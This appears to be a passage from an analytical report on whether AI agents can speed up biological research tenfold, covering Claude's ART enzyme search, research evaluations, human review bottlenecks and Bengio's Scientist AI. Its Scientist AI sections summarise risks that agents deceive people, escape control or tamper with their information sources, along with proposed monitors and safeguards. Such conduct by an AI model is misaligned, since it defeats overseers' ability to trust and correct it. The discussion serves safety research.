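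### Claude's search for enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic made its strongest claim so far for its AI in biology. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Those scientists belong to a research group that Anthropic formed in the spring.

The scientists chose the type of enzyme and asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic says the agents decided for themselves which leads to pursue.

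One agent noticed short, regularly spaced repeats in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats lay beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* says that Claude compared the arrangement with known systems and wrote a report for the researchers. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

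Human scientists did all the experiments. They first reanalyzed data from a 2022 study of bacteria infected by one such virus and found many small RNA molecules that came from the repeats. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs there too. As Perfil points out, they have not shown that the supposed enzyme works as an enzyme or uses these RNAs to make DNA. Anthropic says early experiments suggest that ART could be programmable, as CRISPR is, but nobody knows what ART does.

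ART is therefore at a stage similar to CRISPR before Mojica matched the spacers with viruses. The next step should go faster for ART, because databases are much larger and researchers now know that repeats like these can matter. But most of the work that made CRISPR useful came after Mojica's discovery.

Anthropic says an expert would need weeks or months for the search, which took the agents 21 hours. If "weeks or months" means two weeks to three months, the agents were about 16 to 100 times faster. But they used up to 20,000 agent-hours, which is ten years of full-time work if one agent-hour equals one human hour. Much of the job could also be split up, with each agent responsible for about 210 genes on average. METR would count a job like this as many separate tasks rather than one long one, so the search is weak evidence that an agent could keep a single line of research going for weeks.

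The search also took less than 1 per cent of the time between the group's formation in the spring and the announcement in late September. Part of that time went into setting up a laboratory. But even if the agents had finished the search in a minute, the announcement could not have come a full day earlier.

### The Copenhagen group's claim

Four days after the announcement, the New York Times reported that a group at the University of Copenhagen had been studying the same system for four years. In the version published by The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), group member Mario Rodríguez Mestre says his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's.

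Mestre had recently completed his doctoral research, for which he used Claude extensively, and had not yet published the work in question. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him calling the two results "essentially the same finding" and rejecting the idea that the groups had merely studied related proteins.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained the model on users' conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's unpublished work. Anthropic had acknowledged from the start that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase. The company claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise other features of the system, including the repeats and the unknown protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped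 discover novel enzyme system*. Amodei added that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

If Anthropic is right about the training data, Mestre's claim strengthens the case that Claude can do this kind of work, because the agents would have reached a result that specialists had also thought worth pursuing, much as Kosmos reproduced unpublished findings. The agents' 21 hours still aren't equivalent to four years of work by Mestre's group, which presumably did much more in that time than look for one pattern. If Mestre's material did reach the model, the search would be poor evidence of independent discovery.

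Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared his results. A success would rule out his conversations as the source. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be less capable.

Someone else may have found ART first, and biologists are divided on how much it matters. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who was not involved, told CNN that the results were very interesting but preliminary, and did not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own announcement. The company has released the results as a preprint, without peer review.

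### Research questions with unpublished answers

A better test would use a research question that people have already answered without publishing the answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test, which they call a "shadow evaluation", in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave AI agents each paper's central question, with six days to work on it and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Each paper's own authors then graded the results.

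The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. The original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

This is probably the most informative result so far on AI autonomy in research. Six days is long enough to satisfy part of Amodei's definition. The agents could write and run every experiment themselves, since the experiments were programs. They had nearly everything a virtual biologist would lack in a real laboratory, but they still couldn't turn working code into a good answer. METR's staff found something similar when they rejected evaluations that models had designed.

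But two questions are too few to establish a failure rate. An agent that succeeded 77 per cent of the time would still fail both of two independent attempts about 5 per cent of the time. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to a different but reasonable one, although they knew the questions better than anyone else. A newer model might do better, so repeating the test regularly with new papers would be useful.

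### How far the cases are from a virtual biologist

| Case | Who chose the problem | Time unattended | Who ran the experiments | Who checked the result | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | People | Between rounds of laboratory work | People | The developers, with tests on cells | A proposed use for a known type of drug |
| Kosmos | People, who also supplied the data | Up to 12 hours | Nobody; it analysed existing data | Independent scientists checked a sample of statements | Four findings, by the developers' count |
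| Co-Scientist | People | While it generated hypotheses | People | Laboratory tests on cells | Possible leukaemia treatments among existing drugs |
| Claude's enzyme search | People chose the enzyme type; agents chose the leads | 21 hours | People | Anthropic's own scientists | Repeats and a second gene beside a known enzyme; priority in dispute |
| Agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues | People | Six days | The agents, on computers | Authors of the original papers, who rejected both results | Little progress on either question |

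People chose the problem every time, although Claude's agents had a lot of freedom in how to work on it. None of these systems decided that a problem deserved ten years of work, as Mojica did with a strange pattern in DNA. The tests by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to choose good smaller goals even when people have set the broad aim.

Robin is the best documented case in biology, because it went from a disease to a tested drug and used the results of one experiment to plan another. This is roughly what a virtual biologist would do. But Robin worked on one question, with a fairly standard test that gave clear numbers, and it didn't have to keep the project going for years or decide when to abandon it. Its result isn't close to a discovery on the scale of CRISPR, and ART could become one only if its function turns out to be useful.

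Robots have done some of the bench work in other projects, such as the one that tried 36,000 reaction mixtures. Combining that project's robots with Robin's planning and Kosmos's long runs would get closer to what Amodei describes. But it would also combine their errors, and an experiment based on a wrong interpretation wastes cells and weeks as well as computer time.

Developers reported almost all of the successes, and they can choose which ones to publish. Kosmos's accuracy figure comes from outside scientists, but they were taking part in the developers' study, and the six-month estimate comes from collaborators. Kirgis and colleagues, however, had to choose their two questions before anyone knew how the agents would do. Their test was the most independent and gave the worst result, which is a good reason to be cautious about the others. But it covered AI research rather than biology,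 so it doesn't show how often a system like Robin would fail.

### What Anthropic is doing towards the forecast

Anthropic's work in the life sciences started with helping scientists. The company presented its February partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute as a response to how much data laboratories now produce. Scientists still interpret experiments and develop hypotheses largely by hand, and can't keep up. Grace Huynh of the Allen Institute and Anthropic's Jonah Cool told Fortune that these bottlenecks can make research take years. Agents that remove them could save a lot of time even if scientists keep making all the decisions.

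Claude Science, which followed in June, does more of the work itself. Research & Development World describes it as a workbench with more than 60 scientific databases and connectors. One agent coordinates the work and creates specialist agents for particular tasks, while another checks citations and calculations before the user sees the result. That check is sensible given Kosmos's error rate, although a reviewer built on the same model as the agents it checks may miss the same mistakes.

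In January, Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, warned against letting Claude run "open-loop", writing clinical trials and dealing with the FDA with no people involved.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August, presents two experiments as evidence that Claude can reduce the time and computational expertise that complex scientific tasks require. It also acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where checking an answer is relatively quick. In mathematics, for instance, agents have been solving several problems a month from the Erdős problems, a famous collection of open questions. Checking answers in biology takes longer and costs more.

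Anthropic has built a wet laboratory, used for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that real laboratory work will remain the final test in biology for a while, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). The company does some experiments there and others with outside partners. One person familiar with the plans said it wants Claude to direct laboratory robots with limited human intervention, but Kauderer-Abrams said laboratory automation is in its "very early innings".

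Li Jia writes in *Anthropic悄悄建起生物实验室* that in August Anthropic launched a Model Hardware Standard, meant to let AI systems control laboratory equipment directly. In June it had announced its own drug programme, aimed at early research that conventional drug companies neglect because the likely returns are too low. It also bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. Anthropic isn't running clinical trials for now.

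Anthropic's stated aim for its laboratory involves less AI autonomy than the 2024 essay describes. The company wants a new way of doing biology "in which agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". This may only describe what works today, and Amodei has not ruled out Claude operating the equipment itself, with safeguards. But if people take part in every step, their time will limit how fast the research can go.

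Anthropic repeated its hopes for medicine in its October 2026 prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's claim that AI will profoundly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and others. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes ART as a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". On the day of the announcement, Amodei had written that Anthropic suspected ART could be a new gene-editing mechanism. The prospectus is worded more carefully, which is unsurprising because investors can sue over misleading statements in it.

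The prospectus also warns that people could use AI to design biological weapons, and says that Anthropic has strict guardrails and gives trusted users special access. Such controls might also slow legitimate research, especially if an agent must stop whenever an experiment looks dangerous. Turner points to another warning, that preventing AI's harms and spreading its benefits is to some degree in tension with a for-profit company's incentives. Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in people believing its forecast, and most of the evidence about Claude's work in biology comes from Anthropic.

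### What drug companies have found

Drug companies have an interest in finding out whether AI works, because they pay for the experiments when it doesn't. Jeff Leiden, the sceptical chairman of Vertex, has said that his company tested some 50 AI companies, which is much broader experience than any single demonstration provides. But this is one executive's account, and tests of today's products can't show what an AI as capable as the one Amodei describes would do.

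Marcus's *F Cancer* quotes David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, as saying that chatbots aren't particularly good at biology or chemistry questions because they have learned human language, not the language of those sciences. This is a fair criticism of a model that answers from memory. An agent such as Robin can avoid some of the problem by looking up papers and analysing measurements, but good data is still scarce. Lilly evidently finds the technology useful anyway, since CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* reports that the company gives its employees access to Claude.

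Chris Boerner, chief executive of Bristol Myers Squibb, another customer, said at an Anthropic event that the industry should be wary of promising to cure cancer "in our lifetime", MedCity News reports. But he also said that the company now screens all of its small-molecule drug candidates with AI before they reach a wet laboratory, and is on track to beat its target of cutting development times by 30 per cent.

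Cutting development time by 30 per cent makes development about 1.4 times faster. If the cut applied to the whole 10-to-15-year path from idea to pharmacy, a drug would take 7 to 10.5 years. A tenfold speedup would shorten the same path to between 12 and 18 months. Boerner's target gives a sense of what a large, experienced customer expects from the AI it can buy today, but it doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which is about a much more capable AI.

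Companies can also abandon a drug that works because it would earn too little. Marcus cites Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, on the cancer drug tanespimycin, which was difficult to produce and had too little time left on its patent to justify further investment. New antibiotics sell poorly because doctors should use them sparingly to avoid resistance. A virtual biologist could discover more such drugs without making them more profitable.

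Anthropic's decision to work on neglected diseases partly addresses this, as long as the company is willing to lose money or can make the research cheap enough. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan told CBS News that he doesn't think the company has worked out how to make its life-science research lucrative.

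## How much of the forecast survives with less autonomous AI

Anthropic wants people to take part in every step of its laboratory research, whereas Amodei's forecast describes an AI that works alone for weeks. Taking part could mean looking briefly at a plan or doing most of the work.

Suppose scientists must still do a share h of the work on each project at their old pace. Even if AI does everything else instantly, the speed-up has a limit:

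largest speed-up = 1/h

Amdahl's law applies here again, with human work as the part that never gets faster. If people keep half the work, research can go at most twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, they can keep at most 10 per cent, and only if AI needs no time for the other 90 per cent. If they keep 8 per cent, AI must do the rest 46 times faster than people would to reach that tenfold speed-up, and if they keep 5 per cent, 19 times faster.

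In one way, human work is a tighter limit than slow experiments. A laboratory can start other projects while cells grow, but a scientist can't spend the same hour on two projects. Unless there are more scientists, the 1/h limit applies to the number of projects they finish each year as well as to the length of each one.

### Removing autonomy in steps

A project might need 1,000 hours of scientists' work: 50 to choose the question, 300 to read and plan experiments, 450 to analyse the results, and 200 to check them and write them up. These figures are illustrative and exclude work at the laboratory bench.

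A narrow prediction tool calculates one thing, such as the shape of a protein. Scientists still choose the question, plan the experiments and interpret the results. If the tool replaces 100 hours of analysis in a 1,000-hour project, the scientists still have 900 hours of work to do.

A question-answering model can help scientists with almost everything, but only when they ask. They have to describe the problem, supply the data, judge each answer and decide what to do next. If the model halves the time for everything except choosing the question, 525 hours remain.

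When a scientist must approve every stage, the agent does the reading, planning and analysis itself but stops for permission before each experiment or change of plan. If there are 20 approvals at five hours each, scientists spend 150 hours on the project, including the 50 for choosing the question. If they take a week to get to each approval, the project also takes 20 weeks longer.

When an agent reports only at the end, people still have to choose the question and do the final review. If the review takes 20 hours, the two tasks take 70 hours in total.

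| Type of AI | What still waits on people | Hours of scientists' work | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow prediction tool | Everything except one calculation | 900 | 1.1 times |
| Question-answering model | Asking, supplying data, judging answers and every decision | 525 | 1.9 times |
| Agent with approval at every stage | The choice of question and 20 approvals | 150 | 6.7 times |
| Agent that reports at the end | The choice of question and the final review | 70 | 14 times |

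In this example, research speeds up most when the AI starts to link the steps by itself. The closely supervised agent could still just reach the tenfold limit if each approval took two and a half hours instead of five. But a scientist with only that long to check a plan based on hundreds of papers would mostly have to trust it, so the agent would in practice be autonomous.

Bench work could cancel most of these gains. If the project also needs 1,000 hours of bench work, and people do it at the old pace, even the agent that reports only at the end speeds up the whole project by a factor of less than 1.9. A tenfold speed-up would need robots or many more technicians, no matter how little supervision the AI needed.

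### What AlphaFold sped up

AlphaFold, which Amodei offers as a proof of principle, has almost no autonomy. It only predicts the shape of whatever protein a scientist gives it.

AlphaFold made that one task much faster. Harvard Medicine (2024) describes how John Kendrew, seeking the structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, tried penguin, tortoise and porpoise meat before whale meat gave him good enough crystals. He then had a squad of workers do the calculations. According to Fudan University's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, AlphaFold2's predictions were more than 90 per cent accurate when its developers presented them. Fortune (2022) reported that it became a standard tool for molecular biologists almost overnight.

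AlphaFold's effect on the rest of biology was more mixed. *What's next for AlphaFold and the AI protein-folding revolution* (Callaway, 2022) reported that it saved some scientists time and let others do research that had been wildly impractical, while some found its predictions too unreliable for their work.

Laboratories also still have to do most of the experiments after a model predicts a protein's shape. McCarty writes that nobody really knows whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. To test a newly designed protein, a laboratory has to buy the DNA that encodes it, put the DNA into cells and extract the protein. Better predictions reduce the number of proteins to test, but each test takes as long as before.

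If finding a protein's structure took one year of a ten-year drug project, getting it instantly from AlphaFold would make the project only about 1.1 times as fast. This calculation undervalues AlphaFold because it assumes that scientists keep doing the same projects, and some of AlphaFold's benefit comes from projects that nobody would have attempted without it.

AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can beat people at a hard scientific problem, but much weaker evidence that AI can run research, because people had already chosen the problem, collected the training data and measured structures to check the answers against. A narrow tool might also solve other problems that meet these conditions. But Kohli, who leads science at AlphaFold's developer, Google DeepMind, expects a shift towards open-ended agents that generate new hypotheses.

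### How many results people could check

Even if agents report only at the end of a task, people still have to review the results. Suppose 1,000 scientists each spend 20 hours a week on reviews and take two hours to check each result. Together they can check 10,000 results a week. A million copies of the AI, each delivering one result a week, would produce 100 times as many, so 99 per cent would go unchecked.

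Checking everything would take 100,000 scientists, about a fifth of the life scientists in the United States. Two hours is probably too short, because a copy running nonstop at 10 times human speed does 1,680 hours of human work in a week. If checking that work took 20 hours, checking everything would take a million scientists.

People wouldn't have to check every result, because the forecast needs only about ten major discoveries a year. The same 1,000 scientists could check more than 500,000 results in that time, but they would need to know which ones to check. Suppose 1 per cent of the million weekly results are valuable, and an AI filter passes 80 per cent of those and rejects 95 per cent of the others. It would still pass 57,500 results, nearly six times what the scientists can check in a week. The filter would have to reject 99.8 per cent of the others to bring the total within their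 capacity.

Automatic filters for research ideas don't seem to be very good yet. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators, including the best models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. But a small model trained on the scientists' ratings beat the leading models by up to 27 per cent and was as consistent as human peer reviewers, so AI could plausibly take over part of the filtering.

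But these scientists preferred ideas resembling their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. A filter trained on their ratings would probably reproduce both preferences. It might have rejected Mojica's explanation of CRISPR, as the journals did.

Experiments can settle some questions without a reviewer, but *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that each biomedical test is only partly informative. In the arrangement it describes, AI keeps comparing hypotheses with new results and records which hypothesis led to which result, while scientists choose the experiments. Choosing experiments seems a good use of scientists' time, because a wrong choice wastes laboratory space. Laboratories can run only so many experiments, so scientists would face far fewer than a million choices a week.

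### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, thinks AI could speed up science without being an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents might deceive people or escape their control. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would keep no memory between questions, and the real-world effects of its answers would not influence its training.

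Research would then run in a cycle. Scientist AI gives each competing theory a probability and proposes experiments that could tell the theories apart. People carry out the experiments or simulate them, and the results become data for the next round. The system favours experiments with a high information gain:

information gain = uncertainty before the experiment − expected uncertainty after it

If two theories are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. An experiment that would come out the same under both theories provides no information. One that would be positive 90 per cent of the time under the first theory and 10 per cent under the second provides about 0.53 bits on average. The AI can estimate this information gain without a laboratory. It picks a theory at random according to the probabilities, simulates a result under that theory, and calculates how much the result would change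 the probabilities.

Scientist AI could therefore do much of the planning and analysis. But information gain only measures how much an experiment would reveal about the theories under consideration. People would still have to choose which disease to study, and whether an experiment that yields half a bit next week is better than one that yields 0.8 bits next year. They would also have to take part in every round, so in the 1,000-hour illustration Scientist AI would probably fall between the question-answering model and the agent with approvals, with a maximum speed-up between two and seven times.

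Progress in 2026 was mostly in theory and funding. In July, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argued that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous version of the system's predictor. Their main result is a bound:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the data about equally well. C is the most that training could multiply this fraction by. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and his colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world.

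The bound follows from simple algebra if C has a limit, so the safety case depends on the arguments for small values. The design also needs a way to rewrite its training text so that "someone claimed X" stays separate from "X is true". So far the paper gives only requirements for this step, not a finished algorithm.

In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) expects the system to speed up scientific breakthroughs, but BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes it mainly as a monitor for other AI systems. LawZero was still developing it in late 2026, so nobody can yet measure how much it would help researchers.

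### Whether choosing experiments brings agency back

A Scientist AI that plans research might become an agent after all, because choosing an experiment, reading the result and choosing the next one is what an agent does. Bengio and colleagues conceded much of this in 2025, writing that someone could turn the system into an agent by asking how to achieve a goal and feeding back what happened after each action. Even a request for a plan might introduce some agency.

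Their own research cycle also feeds results back to reduce uncertainty. They recognise that a system designing experiments for this purpose might try to tamper with its sources of information, and they suggest preventing it from considering experiments that involve such tampering.

The cycle is not an agent mainly because there are people between the rounds. They stay in control if they read each proposal and decide what to do with it, but the research has to wait for them. Research goes faster if software sends each proposal straight to a laboratory robot, but then the predictor, the software and the robot together form an agent.

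LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a design in which auditable code, separate from the predictor, would handle actions such as searching and using tools. The predictor would estimate the harm from each action and block the risky ones. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic program proposes installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences.

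Such a system could in principle work unattended for weeks, which is the autonomy Amodei's forecast needs. Bengio mainly wants to remove goals that nobody gave the AI, so the two proposals are more compatible than they appear. But the July argument covers only the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built around it to later work. They also note that blocking an action is cautious only when doing nothing is safe. In a laboratory, blocking an action at the wrong moment could ruin a month's cell culture, though that loss is small compared with the harms they want to prevent.

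### How few hours people might need

One reply to all these limits is that choosing problems and reviewing results may take people very little time. The human share shrinks as the tasks get longer. If a scientist needs five hours to set a task and check the result, that is 12.5 per cent of a 40-hour task but only 1.25 per cent of a 400-hour one. Long tasks fail more often, however, and scientists have to review the failures too:

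largest speed-up = q × L / c

L is the length of the task in hours of human work, q is the agent's chance of success, and c is the hours people spend on each attempt. This assumes a failed attempt is worth nothing, which is a little too pessimistic.

With Ord's constant failure rate, an agent with a 16-hour time horizon gives the largest speed-up on tasks of about 23 hours, of which it completes 37 per cent. If each attempt takes five hours of people's time, that speed-up is only 1.7-fold. A tenfold speed-up requires a horizon of about 94 hours, and the best task length is then about 136 hours, or more than three working weeks. Amodei's "weeks" therefore seems about right for the speed-up he predicts.

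If horizons keep doubling every four to seven months, they would grow from 16 to 94 hours in 10 to 18 months, at least for software tasks. If people needed to spend only one hour on each attempt, a horizon of 19 hours would be enough. Making results easier to check could therefore matter as much as making the AI more autonomous. An hour may be enough for a program that comes with good tests, but it seems far too short for three weeks of biology work.

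### What less autonomous AI could still achieve

A smaller speed-up could still be valuable. If cancer death rates fall by 2 per cent for each ordinary year of progress, doubling the pace for ten years would cut them by 33 per cent instead of 18. That would save a great many lives, but it would not come close to eliminating most cancer.

A fivefold speed-up would satisfy the loosest reading of Amodei's forecast, since it would bring 50 years of progress in ten. In the illustration, the agent that needs approval at every stage could reach that speed if robots or extra technicians did the bench work.

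Discoveries that come from well-defined problems or from facts already in the literature are the parts of the forecast that depend least on autonomy. Narrow tools can solve some well-defined problems, as AlphaFold did. A question-answering model could suggest connections between published findings, and people could test the most promising ones. Some of the "hundreds" of discoveries that Amodei thinks are waiting might be made this way.

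A tenfold rate that lasts for years depends much more on autonomy. If every project still needed people for half the work, millions of AI copies could at most double the pace. Research on artificial neural networks, which Amodei hopes will help explain the brain, would lose even more of its speedup, because it has no slow laboratory stage and waiting for human attention would quickly become the main delay.

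The AI would mostly need freedom to work for a long time and choose its own methods, because planning and analysis take up most of a scientist's hours. People could keep control of budgets and broad goals without slowing the research much, as long as they made decisions quickly. But if people chose all the questions, discoveries that begin with an odd question, as CRISPR did, might not come much faster than they do now.
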